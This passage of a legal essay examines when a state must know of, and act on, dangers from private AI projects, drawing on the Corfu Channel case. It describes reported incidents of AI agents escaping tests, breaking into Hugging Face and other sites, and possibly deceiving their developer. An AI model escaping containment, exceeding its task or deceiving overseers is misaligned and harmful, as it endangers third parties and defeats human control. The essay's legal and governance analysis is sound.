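OpenAI may not have been obliged to report the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays a report by Politico that it fell outside California's disclosure rules, as did similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta made public days later. Arnold and Llerena were less certain. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every means available, and that the test had not been designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was the increased risk of catastrophe, since the break-in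 injured nobody and did limited financial damage. More broadly, they object, persuasively, that a company has to know a great deal about an incident before it can tell whether the law applies, although the purpose of a report is to find such things out. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local he believed that bill would have covered the incident.

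California learned more by investigating OpenAI. Its attorney general sued the company on 16 November, and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the complaint. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of the full set of incidents. The company allegedly answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, notified the organisations affected and engaged constructively with the attorney general.

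No court has yet decided who is right about OpenAI's conduct. Whatever the outcome, the complaint is good evidence of what California knew by mid-November, because the attorney general's office has firsthand knowledge of what it was told. The office knew of dozens of incidents but, by its own account, did not know what had happened in most of them. It therefore had actual knowledge of a pattern, and a reason to investigate further, but did not know of any particular danger that remained.

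### Published reports and warnings from staff

Companies also announce some dangers publicly. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on the model, according to Fortune (2026). Publication does not prove that a particular official read the announcement, but the NSA was by then helping to run a programme to test for this ability, so it is easy to infer that somebody there did. If nobody had, the case for constructive knowledge would be about as strong as it can be, since a working government would normally learn of such an announcement.

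Other publications show knowledge only of a general risk. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, is a review of the science by about 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The report is the nearest equivalent in this field to the climate assessments that the International Court of Justice relied on in 2025, but governments approve the summaries of those assessments line by line and do not approve the AI report this way. A claimant could use the report to show what an informed government should have recognised, but not to prove that a minister accepted any given finding.

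A warning from a government's own services is better evidence of what that government knows. In June 2026 a joint statement from the Five Eyes countries, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged leaders to prepare for attackers who use advanced AI. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes its forecast: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement named no company. None of the five governments could now plausibly deny knowing about the general risk, but that is far from knowing that a particular model in a particular building is about to cause harm.

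Employees can supply the missing detail. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the attorney general or to federal authorities. An engineer who names the model and explains which safeguard has failed puts the state on notice. He may be mistaken, so his report proves only that officials received an allegation of danger. Under the reasoning in *Ukraine v. Russia*, a credible allegation can still be enough to call for an investigation.

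Public warnings are usually vaguer. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Officials should take such a view seriously because the writer had read the agents' transcripts. They can use it to decide where to investigate, but not to establish what they would find.

### What governments do not see

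The largest gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. The agreements with CAISI provide for tests before a model's public release, but a developer may have been using the model for months by then. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own systems, often using versions with fewer safeguards than the public ones. The EU's AI Act generally does not cover research and testing done before a model reaches the market. California's quarterly summaries are an exception, but they depend on what the company has chosen to assess.

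Legal thresholds create another gap. The number of computing operations used to train a model does not measure how dangerous it is, so a developer that finds a way to train an equally capable system with fewer operations can stay below the threshold. The revenue test has a narrower effect, because a start-up that passes 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million must still report critical safety incidents in California, though it does not have to send summaries about internal use.

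Small or secretive developers usually rent their computers, and the companies that supply them know who their customers are. *From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on how states might exercise due diligence over AI, proposes that governments require these suppliers to identify customers, keep records and report defined kinds of high-risk activity. The suppliers would then be the closest equivalent to the lookout posts over the Corfu Channel. Without such a rule, their records stay private, and what they know does not count as the state's knowledge, just as what the developers know does not.

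Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a government can no longer excuse these gaps by saying that it had not thought of an internal test as a danger to outsiders. If it does not ask what companies are running internally, it has failed to follow up a warning.

### Building a case from abroad

Suppose that another country suffers an attack by an unreleased American model, and wants to prove that the United States knew about the danger beforehand. Much of the relevant material exists in writing, which is already an improvement on 1946, but the most useful documents are the hardest to get:

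| Record | Can a foreign government obtain it? |
|---|---|
| Statements by the NSA and the companies on cryptography | Yes |
| Companies' safety frameworks and risk reports | Yes, apart from redactions |
| METR's report on the Hugging Face attack | Yes, apart from OpenAI's redactions |
| California's complaint against OpenAI | Yes |
| Reports to California on incidents and internal use | No |
| Whistleblowers' reports to California | No |
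| Full results of government tests | Generally no |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 California must publish anonymous, aggregated figures on incidents each year. These might show that officials had received a dozen reports, but not whether one concerned the model in question. The federal Freedom of Information Act forbids intelligence agencies, including the NSA, to release records to foreign governments. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) notes that the White House finalised the testing programme's framework in August but had not published it.

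The claimant would therefore have to reason from what officials did, as Britain reasoned from Albania's gunfire and telegrams. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after reviews much stricter than the public knew. If a claimant could prove this for the model that later caused the harm, it would be powerful evidence, since officials do not normally hold back a leading company's product without a reason. But they may have acted for another reason, such as a fear that foreign spies would steal the model, so the claimant would have to show that they acted because of the danger that later materialised.

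The cryptography case shows how an innocent explanation can weaken an inference of this kind. On 2 December the NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption. Its guidance told them to remove several older methods, including some in wide use on ordinary websites, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). This haste suggests that the agency had learned something, but governments had long planned the same move because of quantum computers, and the President had signed an order to accelerate it in June. Without the NSA's admission that companies had reported discoveries, the guidance would not have proved much. For the same reason, the June order does not show that the government already knew of the weaknesses.

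An official's refusal to comment is even weaker evidence of what a government knows. In early 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, and the company disputed the accusation. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors commonly give this answer whether or not they are investigating, so nobody can infer from it what they know.

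Company secrecy and state secrecy are worse together than either is alone. A test result about a model's hacking ability may be a trade secret for the developer and classified information for the government, and each can decline to release it out of respect for the other. In the cryptography case, the two sides consulted on what to tell the public. OpenAI decided which dates METR's investigators would cover and could redact any non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. A foreign court could accept that assurance about the agents' behaviour, but it would not learn from the investigation what officials knew, which the investigators did not set out to determine.

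A claimant under this arrangement has a source of evidence that Britain lacked in 1949, because the company keeps its own copies of what it tells the government. An AI company facing a lawsuit may be eager to prove that it told the government everything, and when. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered that they had reported the weaknesses promptly, which helped their reputations and also established that the government knew. If California's case goes to trial, OpenAI may have reason to produce its correspondence with officials.

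### How far the comparison with look-out posts goes

Albania's look-out posts helped to prove what it knew in the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, and laws that require AI developers to report incidents allow a similar argument. If a developer discovered a critical safety incident on 1 March, California should have had a report by 16 March. A court could infer that California received the report, unless there was reason to think that the developer had broken the law.

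The lookouts at St George's Monastery were Albanian soldiers, and they did not have to decide whether a ship was dangerous before reporting it. An AI company's engineers do not work for the state, which knows nothing of an event until the company reports it. The company reports only after concluding that the event fits a narrow legal definition, and it has an obvious interest in concluding otherwise.

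The naval officers' experiment on the hill above Saranda would also be harder to repeat with AI. If the developer had kept the same version of the model, an expert could rerun a government's test and show what the testers must have seen. But if the company never submitted the model or reported the incident, no official was in a position to see anything, and the expert would have nothing to reconstruct.

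A government tester is closer to the Albanian look-outs in the Corfu Channel case than a company's safety team is, because the tester works for the state, sees the model's behaviour directly and has superiors to report to. Under a voluntary system, however, testers see only the models that companies agree to show them, whereas the minelayers off Saranda could not choose whether they were visible from the coast.

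## How much a state must know before it must act on a private AI project

No international court or worldwide treaty has settled what a government must know about a private AI project before it owes other states a duty to act. Maroz (2026), in *Principles of Responsible State Behavior*, finds only one treaty devoted to AI, a 2024 Council of Europe convention that not every state is free to join, and considers a United Nations treaty premature while the risks remain uncertain. The older rules on due diligence are not much clearer. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's work on the topic, said in a speech published by the Council of Europe that it is often unclear what these rules require and when they apply.

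Any answer is therefore an argument from rules that courts and governments made for other dangers. UNIDIR draws two conditions from the Corfu Channel judgment: the state knows of a potential harm from its territory to another state's rights, and reasonable action could prevent or reduce that harm. A government may meet only one of these conditions. It may have full legal power over an AI company but not know what the company is doing, or it may know of a danger but have no useful way to act on it.

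### Coco and Dias's argument

Coco and Dias apply the Corfu Channel rule directly to AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The rule covers harmful acts by private actors, even if no state is behind them.
2. A state breaches the rule if it knew, or should have known, of the act.
3. It is well documented that AI may fail in situations it was not trained for.
4. A state should therefore have known of any harm that results when someone uses AI in such a situation.

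They give the example of a state that allows companies on its territory to use facial recognition software on ethnic groups in another country, although nobody trained the software to recognise those groups. In their view, the state should have known that this could undermine the rights of the other country and its people.

The judgment supports the first premise, since the Court applied the rule even though nobody had identified the minelayers. But the act must infringe another state's rights, and many AI failures do not clearly do so. A company whose software confuses foreigners' faces may treat those people unfairly, but it is less obvious which of their state's rights it has infringed. Human rights law may help. Oyarzábal told the International Law Commission that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad. He also observed that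 nobody has yet drawn a clear line between the due diligence that states owe and what is expected of companies.

The judgment rests on actual knowledge, so the second premise needs support from later law, which is divided. The African Union and nine individual states accept constructive knowledge (what a state should have known) for cyber operations. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, does not accept that due diligence is binding in cyberspace at all. *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer, 2024) supports a duty to have known but rejects a presumption of knowledge, even a rebuttable one, so a claimant would still have to show what should have alerted the government.

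The technical premise is true but dated. *AI and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* also describes AI as brittle in environments it has not met before, which engineers call distributional shift. Coco and Dias wrote in July 2021, when almost every AI system performed one narrow task. Their examples are mistakes a person would easily avoid, such as a self-driving car taking lines of de-icing salt for lane markings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 failed differently. They were good at breaking into computers and used this skill on a target outside the test. According to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three websites, also during testing. A claimant today would do better to cite these incidents, because they resemble the danger to other states much more closely than a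 general tendency to make mistakes does.

However, the conclusion does not follow, because a government can know that AI systems fail without knowing that a particular system will fail or whom it will harm. In 1946 every government in Europe knew that the war had left mines at sea, but to win its case Britain had to show that Albania knew about the minefield off Saranda. The conclusion would also treat the state as knowing of almost every harm a general-purpose model did abroad, since such a model constantly receives requests unlike anything in its training data. That comes close to presuming knowledge from control of territory, which the Court refused to do.

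The facial recognition example is more convincing than the principle it illustrates because it includes details the principle lacks. The state has allowed a particular use of the software on particular people, despite a particular gap in its training. Officials who knew all this could have seen the danger without a general theory of AI. If they did not know what data the company had used, the claimant would have to show that they should have asked.

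### What a known type of failure can prove

General knowledge can still matter at an earlier stage. An Institute for Law & AI article on American negligence law and injuries caused by autonomous AI agents proposes that courts use broad categories to decide whether anyone owed the victim a duty of care. Courts would consider the detailed facts later, when deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether this caused the injury. Similarly, knowledge of a type of failure could oblige a state to supervise AI developers without establishing that it should have foreseen a particular accident. Rules for private lawsuits in America do not bind states, but this division preserves the sound part of Coco and Dias's argument without its unsupported final step.

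Other writers disagree about whether AI's unpredictability helps the state or the claimant. Partnership on AI staff write in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop AI agents, whether any harm comes from malfunction or misuse. But they warn that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harms, and an agent's actions may not be foreseeable.

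Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, thinks AI's opacity makes an objective test more necessary. If nobody can reconstruct why a system acted as it did, a court should ask what was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed it. The Stuxnet computer worm spread beyond the industrial equipment it was reportedly built to attack, and Marques treats such spread as a foreseeable risk of this kind of weapon. Only an unprecedented form of manipulation by someone else might break the causal chain between the state's act and the harm.

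This is persuasive for the systems Marques has in mind, which states themselves deploy. A state that launches a cyber weapon chooses the weapon, the target and the moment, but a government makes none of these choices for a private laboratory on its territory. Coco and Dias argue that states cannot use AI's unpredictability as an excuse for inaction, because they already know about it. They are right, and their argument does apply to private AI, but it only rules out doing nothing and does not identify which project the state should have stopped.

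Coco and Dias have a second argument, based on the no-harm principle, which avoids the jump because it requires only a risk of significant harm. It is unclear whether the principle covers harm done through software. They point out that the International Law Commission's rapporteur wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to confine the subject to ecology. They also cite past examples of non-physical harm, such as the cost of relocating people and anxiety about nuclear damage. These examples are little help with a computer break-in, because the relocation and the anxiety both came from physical dangers. Oyarzábal mentions better evidence from the climate proceedings, where several states argued that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm. Other states have resisted the same idea for cyberspace.

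### Three possible thresholds

Much of this disagreement is about how specific a government's knowledge must be. A court could draw the line in three places, each of which suits different duties:

| What officials know | Main legal support | What the state could have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' general warnings about AI | No-harm principle, precaution and the right to life | Inquire, and set up basic oversight |
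| Evidence about an identified model or developer | No-harm principle and, by analogy, treaty duties to investigate credible allegations | Demand answers, require safeguards and, in grave cases, halt the work |
| A harmful operation that is under way | The Corfu Channel rule and the UN experts' voluntary norm of 2015, as clarified in 2021 | Stop the operation and warn those at risk |

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that general warnings are enough to oblige a state to act. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and that most experts who warn of it do not call it probable. But they regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law. It holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures if delay could lead to irreversible harm. They argue that this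 principle and the right to life together oblige states to regulate AI development now.

The 2025 climate opinion of the International Court of Justice gives them some support. Maroz quotes the Court's statement that risk depends partly on the severity of the harm, and extinction is the most severe harm possible. In an abstract in International Law Reporter's *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states* (2026), the law professor Surya Subedi writes that the Court appears to have turned due diligence from a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard, which may affect businesses.

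The best objection to this threshold is that a general warning does not identify whom a government should act against. Such a warning is a good reason to ask developers what they are doing, but it would justify halting all of them or none. The legal basis is also uncertain. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and states have accepted it mainly for the environment. Under the right to life, a state owes duties chiefly to people within its own jurisdiction. This limit doesn't matter for extinction, which would kill those people too, but it does matter for a disaster that happens only abroad. These objections are weaker against a duty to inquire than against a duty to halt, because asking questions restricts nobody's research and may show that no restriction is needed.

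A government can do more when it has evidence about a particular model. An official who has seen a model break into a well-defended practice network can ask how the developer guards it, insist on better security and delay its release. There is no general rule that a state can be responsible only after someone deploys the model. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that states can be responsible at the stage of development or purchase if they fail to ensure that an AI system complies with their international obligations. Her analysis also covers responsibility connected with private developers, but it concerns military systems, which states usually buy, so it applies only partly to a laboratory that sells to the public.

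A private AI project's dangerous ability can give a government a duty to require safeguards, since safeguards are meant to stop an ability from being misused in the first place. The ability alone does not create a duty to halt the project. The fact that a chemical company could make poison gas does not mean it is about to use it. Several leading AI models can now carry out serious cyberattacks, and a government would have to halt all of them if ability were enough. Before it must halt a project, a government should have further evidence, such as evidence that the safeguards have failed or that the developer cannot keep its agents inside a test.

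*From Compute to Coercion* proposes a similar gradation for companies that rent out computing power. Their duties would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what is known about the risk, and the companies' control and means. The most intrusive measure it lists is a targeted suspension of a customer's access. This is a sensible model for a halt, because a government can often stop one dangerous run without closing a laboratory.

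A duty to act on notice of an actual operation has the firmest legal basis, and even states that reject constructive knowledge have little reason to dispute it. UNIDIR reports that, under the UN experts' norm, a state should take appropriate, reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and stop wrongful cyber activity from its territory. But such notice comes late. The agents at Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions within hours, faster than most ministries could respond. If a state owed duties only at this threshold, it would have to respond to AI accidents but would have no duty to prevent them.

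Four hypothetical cases show how the thresholds apply. The questions in each are what officials know, whose rights are at risk, what officials could do in time, and which duty follows.

### A flaw in encryption used abroad

If a laboratory in state A tells its government that the laboratory's model has found a weakness in an encryption method used by banks and hospitals in state B, officials in A have actual knowledge of an existing hazard. But the Corfu Channel rule is hard to apply here, because the weakness is in the mathematics rather than in A's territory, and nobody in A has attacked B. Oyarzábal observes that a strictly territorial view of due diligence fits cyberspace poorly, but states have not agreed on a replacement.

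B's better argument for a warning rests on elementary considerations of humanity, which apply even without an unlawful act. It is strong for the hospitals, where an attack could kill patients, and weaker for the banks. Governments have done little to support a broader duty to warn. Kreuzer finds them reluctant to commit to notifying one another of dangers in cyberspace. He thinks an obligation to do so is only beginning to emerge, although he treats disclosing vulnerabilities as part of due diligence.

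A's duty over the laboratory is clearer. If the researchers have written a working attack, a thief could take it from A's territory and use it against B. Officials then have evidence about an identified developer, and A should make sure the laboratory guards the attack properly. A does not have to halt the laboratory's other mathematical research. If A's own spies use the weakness against B, their conduct counts as A's own, and the case is no longer about a failure to warn.

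A warning could itself put B in danger. A notice about the minefield off Saranda would have helped ships without helping the people who laid it, but a notice about a weakness in an encryption method can also help attackers. If A explains the weakness to every government, their intelligence services will learn of it too, and some of them will exploit it. Even if A names only the method, attackers will know where to look, and they can now use AI to do much of the search.

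This is a good reason to limit what a warning contains, but not to stay silent permanently. A can first tell the software's maintainers, so that they can prepare a replacement. It can then advise users to switch without explaining why, and publish the details once most of them have switched. Article 14 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm contains a similar compromise. It allows a state to withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, as long as the state cooperates in good faith and provides as much information as it can in the circumstances. The articles cover only physical harm, but the compromise suits encryption just as well.

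To decide whether a delay was justified, a court could look at what A did in the meantime. If engineers were preparing a fix, the delay protected B too. If A moved its own ministries to a safer method without telling B, it would struggle to argue that it had no safe way to help, since it could have advised B to do the same. And if A kept quiet so that its spies could go on reading B's messages, it was not delaying the warning to protect B.

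A might also tell its allies first. This is easy to defend for a few weeks, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, but harder to defend once a replacement is ready. Albania had to notify shipping in general, not just the ships of friendly countries.

### Agents that attack during a test

A laboratory in state A is testing AI agents. Some of them escape the test and break into the computers of a company in state B, and the laboratory tells an official in A while the attack continues. The official knows what is happening, who is running the agents and where. Of the four cases, this is the closest to Corfu Channel, though the official has an easier remedy than Albania's coastguards had. The official can warn the company and order the laboratory to shut the agents down before anyone works out why they attacked.

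A's duty to stop the harm does not depend on whether anyone committed a crime, so it applies even if no human intended the attack. If a ship had accidentally lost its cargo of mines off Saranda and the Albanian authorities had known, they would still have had to warn the British. The lack of human intent could matter in a criminal trial. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) points out that the British offence of unauthorised access requires intent and knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and considers it unclear how such offences apply to an AI agent.

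A's better defence is that an attack on a private company does not violate state B's rights. Governments disagree about what sovereignty protects in cyberspace, and Kreuzer concludes that a rule against violating sovereignty lacks sufficiently clear content. B could rely instead on the no-harm principle, but it would have to show significant harm. Kreuzer regards economic damage as an emerging category of such harm, so B might succeed if the agents had destroyed a valuable business. B's case would be much easier if they had broken into a power company.

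Officials may also know less than this case assumes. HSF Kramer notes that Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement before anyone had identified the attacker. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* describes how victims may have to notify others before they can find out whether the attacker was a criminal group, a state or a laboratory running a test.

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American, so that attack did not lead to a claim between states. If the victim had been in state B, B's police might have sent state A a complaint about an unknown attacker. A would not have known that one of its own laboratories was responsible, but it would have had to investigate, and an obvious first step would have been to ask the few companies that run such tests. A could not reasonably have waited for B to name the laboratory, because A would have been far better placed to find out.

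The agents may finish before any official can react. In that case, A has not failed to stop them, but it still has something to warn B about. If the laboratory's records show that the agents stole passwords or left a way back into the company's network, the danger continues until someone tells the company.

### A government that stops asking

A government repeals the law that required AI developers to report serious incidents. A year later, one of those developers' models disables hospitals in B, and the government says it had no idea the model was dangerous.

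Repeal does not change what officials had already learned. If earlier reports described this model, or a similar failure at the same developer, the state had actual knowledge of at least part of the danger, so B should look for those reports first.

If the danger arose after the repeal, B could allege deliberate ignorance, but it would have to prove that officials suspected something and repealed the law to avoid confirming it. A repeal that came days after an alarming report might suggest this. But governments also repeal reporting rules because they burden small companies or produce useless paperwork, so a court could not infer a bad motive from the repeal alone.

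Constructive knowledge requires no proof of motive, but a court would have to choose a standard to judge the government against. If it used the government's own former law, a state that had never required reports would fare better than one that had required them and then repealed the law. Cautious governments would then avoid adopting such laws. A minimum standard for all states would be fairer. Coco and Dias say that states must acquire the minimum governmental apparatus they need to behave reasonably. For a state that hosts powerful AI developers, this should include some way of learning about serious incidents, whether through a reporting law, government tests or binding agreements. A state that repealed its reporting law but kept a good testing programme might meet this minimum.

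B would also have to show that a reasonable system would have revealed the danger. That may be difficult even if the government was plainly at fault. For example, the attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside California's reporting law, so if a government had repealed an identical law the month before, keeping it might not have revealed the attack.

### Whether the rule punishes governments that test

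Counting only actual knowledge could discourage states from testing AI models. Suppose state A tests a model and finds that it can break into power stations, while state C hosts an equally dangerous model and tests nothing. Only A could be liable for a later attack, so a minister there might close the testing centre after taking legal advice.

A duty to inquire removes much of C's advantage. C should at least have asked its developers some questions, given what scientists and other governments have said publicly about such models, so it has already fallen short of that duty. A has so far done what was required of it. A worrying test result does not by itself make A liable, because due diligence requires reasonable effort, and A can meet that standard by insisting on safeguards or delaying the model's release. A risks liability only if it learns of the danger and then does too little.

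A government that tests competently and misses the danger should be even safer from liability. Its test results are good evidence of what a reasonable inquiry would have found, and so of what the state should have known. A court should be careful not to weaken this defence by judging in hindsight, for example by treating one odd result among thousands as a warning that officials ignored.

Some unfairness remains, because A's records make its mistakes easy to prove and C has no records. One alternative is to make compensation independent of what any government knew. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that researchers have made substantial progress on preventing harm from AI but have neglected liability and compensation, particularly for harm that crosses borders. If developers had to pay for such harm regardless of what officials knew, victims would have less need to sue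 the government that ran the tests. But states would probably need a treaty for this, and no payment could make up for the worst disasters that experts fear.

### A warning that names no project

Hundreds of experts warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but they do not name a company or a model, so officials who read the warning know of only a general risk. The Corfu Channel rule does not help other states at this stage, because nobody has yet done anything contrary to their rights. The no-harm principle is more useful, since it covers disasters even when their probability is low. A government that hosts leading developers should find out which of them are doing the work that the experts fear, and what those developers have concluded about the danger.

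Under UNIDIR's second condition, this duty is not the same for every state. A country with no major developers or data centres has little power to prevent the catastrophe, however well its officials understand it. Druzin and colleagues address their argument to states in general, but a duty to regulate AI development requires much more of the United States than of a state with no AI laboratories.

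The government's next obligation depends on the answers it gets. If developers produce good evidence that they can control their systems, ordinary supervision may be enough. If a developer admits that it does not know whether it will be able to control its next model, officials have evidence about an identified project and should require safeguards or a pause.

Coco and Dias go further where a state itself plans to use AI, saying the state should make sure a system is sufficiently predictable before deploying it, and should avoid machine learning if nobody can explain the system's decisions. If governments applied the same condition to private companies, they would have to halt most of the industry. A court is unlikely to read so much into a duty of reasonable care.

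Suppose instead that the government asks nothing, and one of the projects harms another state. That state could not win its case simply by producing the experts' letter. It would have to show that an inquiry would have led officials to this project, for example because the developer's own engineers had described the danger in writing.

For a catastrophe, it also matters when the breach occurs. Coco and Dias hold that a state breaches the Corfu Channel rule only once the harmful act happens, and the no-harm principle only once harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate for it. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim. Kreuzer, by contrast, does not regard harm as a necessary part of the wrong. But if the duty is to inquire, other states need not win that argument, because a government breaches the duty by failing to inquire. They could complain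 while the developers were still at work and the harm could still be prevented.
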